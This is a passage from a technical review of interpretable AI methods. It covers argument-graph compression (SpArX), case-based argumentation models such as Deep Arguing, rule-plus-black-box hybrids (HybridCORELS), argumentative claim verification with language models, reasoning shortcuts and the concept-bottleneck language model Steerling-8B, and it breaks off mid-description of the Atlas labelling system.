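3. Replace each group with a single neuron. Its bias and incoming weights are the averages for the group, and its outgoing weights are the sums.
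4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF.

The outgoing weights have to be summed because one neuron now replaces several. If two neurons always output the same number and have outgoing weights of 0.6 and 0.5, a single neuron with a weight of 1.1 has exactly the same effect.

Suppose the lender's network has four hidden neurons, all with a bias of 0:

| Neuron | Weight from card | Weight from loan | Weight to approval |
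|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| c | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| d | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Neurons a and b respond only to people with a card and no loan, and c and d only to people with a loan and no card. Merging a with b gives a neuron with incoming weights of 0.9 and −1.1 and an outgoing weight of 1.1. Merging c with d gives its mirror image. The resulting graph has two hidden arguments, with the same meanings as in the first network. If the user asks for only one group, the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, and the merged neuron outputs 0 for everyone.

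| | Original | Two groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both debts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with card only | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Output with loan only | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Output with no debts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input-output unfaithfulness | – | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Structural unfaithfulness | – | 0.04 | 3.28 |
| Cognitive complexity | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last three rows list the measures used to evaluate SpArX. Input-output unfaithfulness is the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' outputs over all cases. For a local explanation, nearby cases count for more, as in LIME. Lower values mean higher fidelity.

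Structural unfaithfulness is the sum of the squared differences between each original neuron's output and the output of the neuron that replaced it. For someone with only a card, neurons a and b output 1 and 0.8 and the merged neuron outputs 0.9, so the two differences contribute 0.01 each. LIME and surrogate decision trees cannot be compared with the network in this way because they have no parts that correspond to neurons. SpArX therefore comes closer than they do to measuring faithfulness.

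Cognitive complexity is the product of the number of groups in each hidden layer. Two hidden layers with five and four groups score 20, as does a single layer with 20 groups. The score is a rough measure of reading effort because it ignores the number of inputs and whether anyone can tell what a group means.

A person reads the compressed graph by checking which inputs most strongly support or attack each hidden argument, and then whether that argument supports or attacks the output. Word clouds can show the most important inputs for each group. Ayoobi and colleagues found that SpArX could give more faithful explanations than LIME and HAP, a method for pruning networks.

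They class SpArX as a post hoc, approximate method, but only the third step introduces an error, provided the translation handles the biases correctly. An exact account of a multilayer perceptron exists, so not every explanation of one has to be an approximation. However, the exact account is the model in another notation, and anyone who couldn't follow the network probably can't follow the graph either. The approximation comes from the limit on how much people can take in, which is the κ in Fossemò and colleagues' definition of a surrogate.

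This supports Rudin's argument when a network is large and its neurons do different things. When many neurons duplicate one another, as in the example, the graph can be made much smaller with almost no error. The only way to tell which case applies is to measure the error.

### What compression loses

In a deep network, SpArX's errors build up from layer to layer. It groups the neurons in every layer by their outputs in the original network, even though the later layers of the compressed network receive slightly different inputs. Kim and Lee compress one layer at a time and recalculate the outputs before grouping the next. They tested this on 569 breast tumour samples, each described by 30 measurements. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, their method reduced input-output unfaithfulness from 0.0131 to 0.0104 (about 21%) and structural unfaithfulness by about 6%.

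Few people would need a 20-layer network for this task, though. Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, trained a network with no hidden layers on the same data, and it classified 98% of the test cases correctly. Such a network is a linear model with 30 named inputs, so a hospital could use it directly and would have no hidden neurons to merge or explain.

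A low overall error also doesn't guarantee that the compressed graph gives the right reasons. In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, Peacock, Mansi and colleagues measured how much each argument and edge influenced the output, before and after compression. They used small networks trained on four datasets, including COMPAS.

Compression preserved the scores for arguments fairly well. With half of the neurons removed, between 64% and 73% of the ten most influential arguments stayed in the top ten. The scores for edges were preserved poorly, with between 23% and 62% of the top ten edges remaining, often about 30%, depending on the dataset and the amount of compression. This is a serious weakness, because the edges are what an argument graph adds to a ranking of features. A reader may learn roughly which parts of the network matter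 but get a wrong idea of which parts affect which others.

Peacock and colleagues also calculated how the compressed graph's weights would have to change to produce a desired output, then carried these changes back to the full network. The full network's output usually moved closer to the desired one, but reached it in only 2% to 21% of cases. They had assumed that each change could be divided equally among the merged edges, which is probably too simple. Still, someone who corrects a fault in the compressed graph can't assume that this shows how to correct the network.

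### Past cases as arguments

A model that is a readable argument graph from the start does not need to be compressed. Čyras, Satoh and Toni study one such method in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*. Its arguments are past cases, and each case counts in favour of its own outcome. Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues generalise the method in *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*.

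Each case is a set of facts with one of two outcomes. A case with more facts is more exceptional than a case with only some of them. There is also a default argument, which has no facts and gives the outcome to assume when nothing else is known. The attacks follow these rules:

- A more exceptional case attacks a less exceptional one if their outcomes differ.
- It doesn't attack if a case with the same outcome as its own lies between the two, because that closer case attacks instead.
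- The new case attacks every past case that has a fact it lacks, since that past case is irrelevant to it.

The model then computes the grounded extension, as the police's tool does. The new case gets the default outcome if the extension contains the default argument, and the other outcome if it doesn't.

Cocarascu and colleagues give a small example in which letters stand for facts, and it can be restated with loans. The lender approves by default. It refused one past applicant who had missed a payment, and approved another who had missed a payment but had a guarantor. A new applicant has missed a payment and rents her home.

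The second case attacks the first, and the first attacks the default. The new applicant has no guarantor, so her case attacks the second. Nothing attacks her case, so the extension contains it. Her case defends the first case by attacking its only attacker, so the extension contains the first case too. The first case defeats the default, so the lender refuses the loan.

The explanation follows directly from the graph. Applicants are normally approved, but an earlier applicant with a missed payment was refused. Another was approved despite a missed payment, but that applicant had a guarantor and this one doesn't. If she had a guarantor, the approved case would be relevant again, the default would survive, and the lender would approve her. The explanation is faithful and the counterfactual is exact, and neither requires a separate procedure.

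Reading the model also reveals a flaw. It would approve somebody whose only recorded fact is a bankruptcy, because no past case mentions bankruptcy. Cocarascu and colleagues applied the method to mushrooms and chose "edible" as the default because it gave the most accurate predictions. A mushroom unlike any in the records would therefore be labelled edible, even though it might be poisonous.

The method also depends heavily on how people describe the cases. In Gould and Toni's 2025 test, it classified only 48% of mushrooms correctly. The likely reason is that each mushroom has only one value for each attribute, such as one cap colour, so no mushroom's facts include all of another's plus something more. Nearly every past case is then irrelevant to a new one, and the method always predicts the default outcome. The other scores, a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.24, are what a model gets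 if it labels every mushroom the same. Using a neural network to select a smaller set of facts first, as Cocarascu and colleagues had done, raised the accuracy to 84%.

### Gradual AA-CBR

Gradual abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (Gradual AA-CBR), a 2025 model by Gould and Toni, replaces the all-or-nothing attacks with weights learned from data. It can handle continuous measurements and more than two outcomes. It has a target argument for each outcome instead of one default, and it predicts the outcome whose target argument ends up strongest.

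The model first gives each case a single number,

h(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d,

where the x's are the features and the θ's are learned weights. A case's starting score depends on h. One case is more exceptional than another if its h is higher, and the larger the difference, the stronger the attack or support between them. Cases with the same outcome support each other, and cases with different outcomes attack. Every step is a smooth or nearly smooth function, so ordinary neural network training can adjust the θ's until the predictions are as accurate as possible.

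The argument graph was 98% accurate on mushrooms, compared with 99% for the comparison network. It scored 86% to the network's 85% on grading brain tumours and 95% to its 98% on breast cancer, and both scored 97% on irises. But the network had no hidden layers, so the experiment compared the argument graph with a linear model, not a black box.

Anyone can read this model's weights θ and see why one case counts as more exceptional than another, which makes it white-box in one respect that its successor is not. However, the graph is large because every training case is an argument. With 200 training mushrooms, 19,900 pairs of cases could have an edge between them.

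Training was also unreliable, and the published figures are the best that Gould and Toni observed. The model learned with only 16% of the random starting weights they tried on the breast cancer data, and 11% on the brain tumour data. With the rest, it tended to predict the same outcome for every case.

### Deep Arguing, step by step

Deep Arguing, from 2026, is meant to overcome these problems. It uses deeper networks to set the scores and edges, and far fewer cases.

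1. **Choosing the cases.** A clustering algorithm divides the training data for each class into five groups, and the model keeps the case nearest the centre of each. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is thus represented by 50 images.
2. **Scoring the cases.** A neural network processes each case. One branch of the network outputs its starting score, and another outputs a list of features, 64 of them for CIFAR-10. The features have no names.
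3. **Comparing the cases.** The model compares two cases feature by feature. With the settings used for CIFAR-10, the result is roughly the share of features on which the first case is higher minus the share on which it is lower. If the first is higher on 48 of the 64 and lower on 16, its exceptionality relative to the second is (48 − 16)/64 = 0.5. In the other direction the result would be negative, so the model sets it to 0.
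4. **Drawing the edges.** The more exceptional case supports the other if they have the same label and attacks it if they don't. The model weakens the edge if a suitable third case lies between them.
5. **Adding the new case.** The new case attacks each stored case with a weight equal to its exceptionality relative to that case, minus 1. If the exceptionality is 0.8, the attack has a weight of only −0.2.
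6. **Predicting.** The model repeatedly applies the formula that gave 0.3 in the first example, and chooses the class whose target argument is strongest.

Suppose there is one stored ship and one stored truck, each with a starting score of 1, and that each of the two targets starts at 0.5. Each stored image supports its own target with weight 0.6 and attacks the other with weight −0.6. The new image also has strength 1, and attacks the ship with weight −0.2 and the truck with weight −0.9. Ignoring any other edges, the strengths are:

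- stored ship: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- stored truck: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- ship target: 0.5 + (0.6 × 0.8) − (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.92
- truck target: 0.5 + (0.6 × 0.1) − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08

The model predicts "ship". Training propagates the error in such predictions back through the graph to adjust the neural network. Extra penalties favor graphs with few edges and no cycles.

In a graph with cycles, the strengths may never settle. Potyka gives an example in which they end up alternating forever between two states. He proves that they settle if the largest weight multiplied by the largest number of incoming edges is below 4, but a graph with dozens of cases can easily exceed that. Step 3 prevents two cases from attacking each other, but longer cycles are still possible because the comparison works rather like a majority vote among the features, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Deep Arguing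 therefore stops the calculation after a fixed number of rounds, between 5 and 90 depending on the dataset. If a cycle remains, the prediction could depend on when the calculation stops.

### How well Deep Arguing predicts

Gould and Toni compared the model with a plain neural network and, on tabular data, with a decision tree. They report macro F1 scores averaged over five runs. Macro F1 combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight.

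| Dataset | Deep Arguing | Plain network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Bank marketing | 76.8 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Chess endgames | 75.9 | 82.4 | 56.5 |
| Covertype (forests) | 67.1 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 76.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.0 | 82.7 | – |
| MNIST (digits) | 96.3 | 93.5 | – |
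| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 84.8 | 81.4 | – |

Deep Arguing is within 1.5 points of the plain network on six of the nine datasets. It is about 3 points ahead on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, but the plain network's scores there varied by about 5 points between runs, so the lead may be due to chance. Its only large loss is on chess, where it is 6.5 points behind.

Deep Arguing may have limits, but it is much easier to train than Gradual AA-CBR, which ran out of memory on five of the six tabular datasets. On the sixth, the brain tumour data, Gradual AA-CBR averaged 34.1, although its best result on a version of the same data a year earlier was 86.

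However, the plain networks are fairly weak baselines. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet32, which normally classifies more than 92% of these photographs correctly, and small image networks usually exceed 99% on MNIST. The comparison networks also used the training settings chosen for Deep Arguing where these applied, and had a single linear layer in place of Deep Arguing's several further layers. Networks with their own settings might well have done better. On the tabular data, the decision tree used default settings with a maximum depth of 10, and Deep Arguing was not compared with boosted trees or an additive model such as the EBM.

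Adding the argument graph usually causes little loss of accuracy compared with a similar network trained in a similar way. The results don't show that Deep Arguing can match the best black boxes, or that it is more accurate than simpler white-box models.

### Which part is white-box

Gould and Toni illustrate the explanations with a photograph that the model classifies as a ship. They show the part of the graph that contains the five stored ships and five stored trucks. The new image makes four of the trucks irrelevant, but only one of the ships, the one photographed from above. The four remaining ships outweigh the remaining truck, so the model predicts "ship".

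This account is faithful to the last stage of the model, since anyone given the scores and edges can repeat the arithmetic and get the same prediction. But the picture leaves out eight of the ten classes and every edge with a weight between −0.25 and 0.25. The full graph has 50 stored images and ten targets and can have more than 1,700 edges, and Gould and Toni themselves call it complex. Filtering it for display is a milder version of what SpArX does, and in both cases making the graph small enough to read introduces the error. The graph for a two-class table is far more manageable, with only ten cases and two targets.

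The neural network that sets the scores and edges is still a black box. A person looking at the ship photographed from above will probably assume that the model rejected it because of the camera angle. That may be right, but the colour of the water is an equally good guess, because the edge is an average over 64 unnamed features. Rudin's saliency maps of a husky also leave the viewer to guess the model's reason.

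People may also misunderstand what "irrelevant" means. In Cocarascu and colleagues' method, a past case with the same facts as the new case is never irrelevant. In Deep Arguing, according to the published formula, two identical images have an exceptionality of 0 relative to each other, so the new image would attack its own duplicate with the full weight of −1. The stored images that survive are those that the new image exceeds on most features, and it needn't resemble them. "This is a ship because it looks like these ships" is therefore a plausible but unfaithful reading of the graph.

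It is also unclear how much the argument graph contributes to the classifications. For CIFAR-10, Gould and Toni first trained the ResNet as an ordinary classifier on the same ten labels, so it had already learned features that separate ships from trucks. They then froze it, removed its final linear layer and trained the argumentative part on top. The layer they removed was itself white-box in the narrow sense, since it only computed weighted sums of 64 features, with visible weights, but few people would call the whole network interpretable for that reason.

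Unlike the linear layer, the graph gives people a small set of real examples that they can inspect and change. If one of the 50 stored images had the wrong label, someone could delete it and recalculate any prediction without retraining the network. For a table of loan applicants, a bank could check whether it still stood by its decisions in the ten stored cases. Gould and Toni haven't tested whether people can find such errors by reading the graph or predict what the model will do with a new case.

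## Systems that divide the work between a symbolic part and a black box

Deep Arguing is a hybrid in which a neural network sets the scores and a readable argument graph turns them into a prediction. A hybrid can also divide the cases instead of the steps, with a readable model deciding some and a black box deciding the others. Both kinds give an exact explanation of part of what the system does. How useful that explanation is depends on what the black box still does by itself.

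### Rules for some cases, a black box for the rest

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, extend CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule alternative to COMPAS. Where a CORELS list ends with a default prediction, their version, HybridCORELS, passes everyone the rules don't cover to a black box such as a random forest. A hybrid for predicting reoffending could look like this:

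- If the person is aged 18 to 22 and male, predict reoffending.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
- Otherwise, use the black box's prediction.

Ferry and colleagues define the system's transparency as the share of cases that the rules cover. At 0 the black box decides everything, and at 1 there is no black box. HybridCORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

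A hybrid system can use rules to decide some cases and leave the rest to a black box. The rules can be chosen to minimize (share of cases the whole system gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules) + β × (share of cases left to the black box), where λ and β set how heavily each added rule and each use of the black box is penalized.

The first two terms work as in CORELS. The third favours coverage, but HybridCORELS sets β so low that this term only breaks ties. The user controls coverage by setting a minimum, and the algorithm rejects every list below it.

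Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, λ is 0.001 and the user wants at least 70% coverage. The algorithm compares two lists:

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 2 | 4 |
| Cases covered | 600 | 700 |
| Mistakes by the rules | 130 | 165 |
| Mistakes by the black box on the rest | 120 | 95 |
| Share wrong | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| Share wrong plus penalty for rules | 0.252 | 0.264 |

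List A is one percentage point more accurate but covers only 60% of the cases, so the algorithm chooses list B, which covers more.

Earlier hybrids did not let users set a minimum coverage. Users could only raise the reward for coverage, which did not guarantee a given level because the search was partly random. With one of these methods, a user who wanted at least 50% coverage on the COMPAS data had to accept about 75% in half of the runs.

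### Which part to train first

In the example, developers train the black box first, so the algorithm can count the black box's mistakes and choose rules that correct some of them. This order suits a company that already has a black box and wants to make it partly readable.

Developers can also build the rules first. The algorithm then has no black-box predictions to count, so it assumes that the black box will make only the mistakes that are unavoidable because people with identical recorded features had different outcomes. An extra rule can never make fewer mistakes than this ideal black box, so the algorithm adds rules only to reach the minimum coverage.

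Next, the developers train the black box on all the cases but give more weight to those the rules don't cover. A setting, α, controls the extra weight. At α = 1, a mistake on an uncovered case counts e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as much as a mistake on a covered one, and at α = 2 about 7.4 times as much. In experiments with AdaBoost, a black box that combines many simple classifiers, α = 2 made it more accurate on the uncovered cases 93% of the time. Very high weights could reduce accuracy when the rules left few cases uncovered, because the black box overfitted them.

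### An example with 70% coverage

Ferry and colleagues tested HybridCORELS on COMPAS records, on census data about income, and on census data about the employment of 203,358 people in Texas. One system for predicting employment, trained rules first, covered 70.1% of the test cases and was right 74.0% of the time. It had six rules:

1. If the person has a disability and is in the highest age band, predict "not employed".
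2. Otherwise, if he is male and the spouse of the household's reference person, predict "employed".
3. Otherwise, if the person is in the highest age band and native-born, predict "not employed".
4. Otherwise, if the person is in the highest age band and female, predict "not employed".
5. Otherwise, if the person is the reference person and has no disability, predict "employed".
6. Otherwise, if the person has a bachelor's degree, predict "employed".

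AdaBoost decides everyone else. The reference person is the member of the household whose relationship to the others the census records.

For a native-born woman in the highest age band who has no disability and is her household's reference person, the first two rules don't apply and the third predicts that she is not employed, which is the complete explanation. The fifth rule would have given the opposite prediction, but it isn't used because the third applies first.

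No rule applies to a man in the middle age band who has a disability, is the reference person and has no degree, so AdaBoost decides his case. He can see exactly why his case went to the black box but not why AdaBoost made its prediction. If AdaBoost predicts that he is not employed, the list still gives him one exact counterfactual, because he would have met the sixth rule with a bachelor's degree.

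Out of 1,000 people, the rules would decide 701 cases and AdaBoost 299, and 740 predictions would be right. Suppose the rules are right for 78% of their cases, or 547 people. AdaBoost must then be right for the other 193, which is only 65% of its cases. The 78% is hypothetical, but the rules are likely to be more accurate on their cases than AdaBoost is on the rest, because training the rules first is meant to pick out the easiest cases. The predictions without an explanation may therefore be wrong more often than those with one.

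Coverage also differs between groups. Every woman in the highest age band gets a rule, but a young adult who lives with his parents and has no degree never does. A bank or public authority that used such a system would give reasons to some groups and not to others, even if overall coverage of 70% sounds high.

### What coverage costs in accuracy

On the income and employment data, the rules in HybridCORELS could cover about 70% of cases while the whole system remained as accurate as the black box alone. Accuracy fell when the rules covered more than a certain share of cases. Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts could certify the rules once and then regularly check only the black box's decisions, which would be much less work than checking every decision.

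On COMPAS, some hybrids were slightly more accurate than the black box alone. In one of them, three rules covered 42.7% of the cases, a random forest decided the rest, and 68.1% of the predictions were right. Ferry and colleagues think using simple rules for part of the data reduces overfitting. They also prove an error bound that is tightest at an intermediate level of coverage, but warn that it is too loose to predict the best level in practice.

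The COMPAS result doesn't necessarily justify keeping the forest. In earlier tests by Angelino and colleagues, CORELS lists with no black box were right 66.5% of the time. The two accuracy figures come from different samples, but the forest probably adds one or two percentage points at most, and it leaves more than half of the defendants without an explanation.

### Imitating a black box with a logic program

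HybridCORELS uses the black box only for cases its rules don't cover, so the rules can't be inaccurate explanations of the black box's predictions. By contrast, the logic programs of Fossemò and colleagues are surrogates for a neural network, which still makes every decision.

The network predicts which of two recipes a person would prefer. Fossemò and colleagues run it on a sample of pairs and give the results to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, which learns logical rules from examples. ILASP looks for a short set of rules that reproduces the network's predictions. Each rule adds a penalty to recipes that meet its condition, and the recipe with the lower total is the predicted preference.

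For example, a program might give recipes 2 penalty points if they contain fish and 1 if they take over an hour. It would rank a slow beef stew, with 1 point, above a quick fish soup, with 2. People can easily put such rules into words.

Fidelity here is the share of pairs that the program and the network put in the same order. ILASP's running time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, which limits how closely it can imitate a large network. Fossemò and colleagues therefore first reduce the number of features with principal component analysis. They report that this raised fidelity and shortened the running time even in the worst cases.

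The penalties explain the program's choices exactly but, as with any surrogate, may not explain the network's. Fossemò and colleagues suggest using the rules to look for prejudice in a black box whose training data are unavailable, though a suspicious rule would only be a reason to investigate.

### A language model's arguments and a fixed formula

A rule list needs a table of facts, so HybridCORELS can't be applied directly to a claim written in ordinary language. For such claims, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, divide the steps:

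1. A language model generates one argument for the claim and one against it.
2. The same model rates how convincing each argument is, from 0 to 1.
3. The claim gets a starting score, which is either the model's own confidence in it or a neutral 0.5.
4. A fixed formula combines the three numbers into a final strength. The verdict is "true" if the result is above 0.5.

The result is a small argument graph of the kind used in SpArX, but with arguments that people can read. If v is the claim's starting score, s the score of the supporting argument and a the score of the attacking one, the final strength is

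v + (1 − v)(s − a) if s is larger, and v − v(a − s) if a is larger.

Their main example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The language model Mixtral supported it with the argument that his works were once controversial, which it rated 0.85. The argument against, rated 0.70, mentioned the lack of precise historical records. The final strength was 0.75, so the verdict was "true". Mixtral answered "false" when asked directly or when asked to reason step by step.

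If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, the formula would have given 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.15) = 0.575. The published score of 0.75 implies that it started at about 0.71. Most of the score therefore came from Mixtral's own confidence, and the two arguments added only about 0.04.

The explanation is exact from the scores onwards, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic. A model's written step-by-step reasoning offers no such guarantee, because it doesn't have to determine the model's answer. But the graph is faithful only to the combined system and not to the language model inside it, since it doesn't explain why Mixtral produced these arguments, why it rated one 0.85, or where the 0.71 came from.

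### Contesting an argument

A reader might object that a controversial book is not necessarily banned and lower the supporting score from 0.85 to 0.30. The attacking argument's score is then 0.40 higher, the claim's strength falls to 0.71 × 0.60 ≈ 0.42, and the verdict becomes "false". In a published example, a user noticed a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changed the verdict from "false" to "true".

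*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns this into a public web tool. Users can move a slider for each argument, add their own arguments and upload documents for the language model to use. The tool recalculates the verdict after each change.

Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim can never weaken the claim, and that raising the score of an argument against it can never strengthen it. This makes contesting an argument predictable, unlike rewording a prompt. However, changing a score can also have no effect. If a claim has two arguments against it, with scores of 1 and 0.6, the formula combines them as 1 − (1 − 1)(1 − 0.6) = 1. If a user lowers the second score to 0.1, the result is still 1, so the verdict stays the same unless she also contests the first argument. Another formula they tested avoids this problem and was almost as accurate.

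Users may also want to know how much a score would have to change to alter the verdict. In the Kepler example, the verdict becomes "false" once the supporting score falls below about 0.41. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for such changes that prefers those with the smallest total change. The search often succeeds on small layered graphs, but in general it may miss a solution that exists.

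The proofs don't show that contesting verdicts makes them more accurate, because a mistaken user can change a correct verdict just as easily. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who reverses a recommendation to prescribe a drug by adding a patient's contraindication to the graph. They list as open questions whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in such a graph, and whether checking the arguments would take longer than working without the system.

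### How much the arguments contribute

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on claims about common misconceptions, claims that need several steps of reasoning, and claims from medical exams. Half of the claims in each set were true, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows their results averaged over seven language models, or eight for the medical claims.

| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medical |
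|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.3% | 67.7% | 65.1% |
| Model's confidence in the claim | 72.4% | 65.4% | 62.0% |
| Arguments, starting from that confidence | 73.6% | 66.1% | 61.3% |
| Arguments, starting from 0.5 | 66.6% | 59.6% | 57.5% |

When the argumentative method starts from the model's confidence, it is about as accurate as asking the model directly and slightly less accurate than having it reason step by step. Freedman and colleagues conclude that people can have contestable verdicts without losing accuracy.

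But the third and fourth rows are nearly the same, so adding the arguments to the model's confidence hardly changed the accuracy. When the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy was four to seven points lower. The more accurate version therefore relies heavily on a number that nobody can inspect. A larger graph, in which each argument had its own supporter and attacker, didn't help that version.

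GPT-4o was the strongest model in these tests, though newer models have long overtaken it. On the medical claims it scored 85% with a direct question, 83% with arguments added to its confidence, and 74% with arguments alone.

Later systems try to make better use of the arguments. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has three small language models generate up to three arguments each, merges those that make the same point, and uses a fourth model to score them, so no model scores its own arguments. In one example, the fourth model gave two obviously invented arguments scores of only 0.05. The combined system was significantly more accurate than the scoring model alone and than earlier argumentative models.

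In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) start every claim at a strength of 0.5, so that the verdict depends entirely on the arguments, and they train the part of the system that scores those arguments. The verdict is "true", "false" or, for strengths between one third and two thirds, "uncertain". On one set of claims, the best argumentative version was right 67.7% of the time, against 65.9% for the best version that predicted the verdict directly. On a set of real-world claims, it scored 47.1% against 48.5%. Without training, the argumentative method reached only 58.5% and 40.6%, so training recovered most or all of the accuracy it lost by relying on arguments alone.

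However, the training mainly rewards scores that lead to the right verdict, whether or not they reflect the quality of the arguments. Freedman and colleagues tested this on sets of arguments that GPT-5 had generated in descending order of quality. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with that order, compared with 0.71 for the scorer that reached 67.7% accuracy. When the researchers also trained the scorer to rank arguments and to score paraphrases alike, the correlation rose to 0.92, but accuracy fell to 58.4%. Users see and contest these scores, so the most accurate scorer gave them less reliable ratings of the arguments.

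### Right answers from wrong symbols

Researchers call a more extreme version of this problem a reasoning shortcut. It can occur whenever a neural network turns raw input into symbols, a correct rule computes an answer from them, and training checks only the answer. The network may learn to match inputs to the wrong symbols and still get every training answer right.

Suppose a network has to read pictures of the digits 0 to 3, and a rule adds up the two digits it reads. The training data contain only two sums:

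- picture of 0 + picture of 3 = 3
- picture of 1 + picture of 2 = 3

If the network assigns a different digit to each picture, eight assignments get both sums right, but only one of them is correct. In another, the network reads 0 as 3 and 3 as 0, and the system explains its first answer as "3 + 0 = 3". The rule and the answer are correct, but the explanation gives the wrong digit for each picture. When the system later has to add the pictures of 1 and 3, it calculates 1 + 0 and gets 1.

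*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as this kind of counting problem, in which a task is safe if exactly one assignment of symbols fits. It attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the task. Here, nothing connects the first pair of pictures to the second, so the network can swap digits within each pair. Adding the sum "picture of 0 + picture of 1 = 1" connects the pairs and reduces the eight possibilities to two. The remaining shortcut swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and labelling a single picture rules it out.

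Labelling some of the symbols is the most direct remedy, but it takes time and money. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) reviews this remedy and many others, and discusses an impossibility result about bounding the risk of shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by building the network around prototypes. With very few labels, this substantially improved the symbols the networks learned on artificial puzzles and real driving scenes.

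In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) instead change the logical part, putting the rules and constraints into a single matrix that takes part in the network's training. They find that how designers connect the logical part to the network strongly affects whether shortcuts arise.

Checking the symbols for contradictions doesn't reveal reasoning shortcuts, because the symbols in a shortcut are consistent with the rules. In the hybrid that Leonelli proposes, the Bayesian network would send inconsistent facts back to the language model to recheck. This could catch an error such as recording a benefit claimant as both employed and unemployed. To find a shortcut, however, someone has to compare the symbols with the original input, as users of the Dutch police's tool do when they confirm the facts it found in their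 complaint. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from human-named concepts, can develop shortcuts too.

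## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to be interpretable

In the argumentative systems just described, a language model writes and scores the arguments, and nobody can follow how it does so. The company Guide Labs has tried to make the language model itself easier to interpret. Its Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, breaks down its score for each possible next word into contributions from named concepts, other concepts it developed in training, and a remainder.

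### Explaining an ordinary language model

Language models are the hardest case for white-box methods. Additive models ignore word order, and a language model produces much more than a single risk score. At each step, it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which has 100,281 tokens in Steerling-8B. Nobody has written a rule list or additive model that does this well, so researchers usually train an opaque network and explain it afterwards.

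A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained one on the language model Qwen 2.5 7B to separate medical messages that needed urgent action from harmless ones. The probe had an AUC of 0.98, but the model's own replies flagged only 45% of the urgent cases, or 73% with a better method of reading the replies. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model contains much more information than it uses in its replies.

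But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, and the information may not be what the researchers had in mind. A doctor had invented 132 of the 144 urgent cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless messages were real. A probe that detected only whether a message was invented would have an AUC of about 0.83.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of features from a large dictionary, which researchers then try to name. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with urgent cases, but adjusting the top 20 didn't change any replies. Their autoencoder was trained on only 400 cases, so it may have been a poor example. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) cite a more general problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report on Steerling-8B. Korznikov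 and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with different random starting points learn different features, and that random autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some standard tests.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but ordinary training doesn't require the written steps to match the computation that produces the answer.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

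Steerling-8B builds on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A network of this type first predicts concepts that people have named, and then predicts the output from those concepts alone:

x → c = φ(x) → y = ψ(c).

Here x is the input, c is the list of concept scores and y is the output. To identify a bird, φ might score "red wings" and "hooked beak", and ψ might use a weighted sum of these scores to predict the species. If the network scores "red wings" wrongly, a person who notices can correct the score and get a new prediction. In the pneumonia data, somebody had recorded the X-ray findings by hand, and φ automates this kind of step.

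The names can mislead because of leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. A concept's score is a number, so it can carry information beyond the concept's name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also contains information about gender. Suppose the score is 0.8 for articles about women's teams and 0.9 for articles about men's. Both scores indicate that the article is about sport, but ψ can use the difference to predict "she" or "he". The explanation would then correctly show how much the "sports" score contributed to the pronoun, but readers couldn't tell from the name that the score affected the pronoun through information about gender.

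Koh and colleagues prevented ψ from promoting leakage by training it on the correct concept labels instead of the scores from φ. That requires concept labels for every training example, which did not exist for language models.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to produce the labels:

1. Atlas splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model, Mistral Small, describes each passage with tags, about 14 million of which are distinct.
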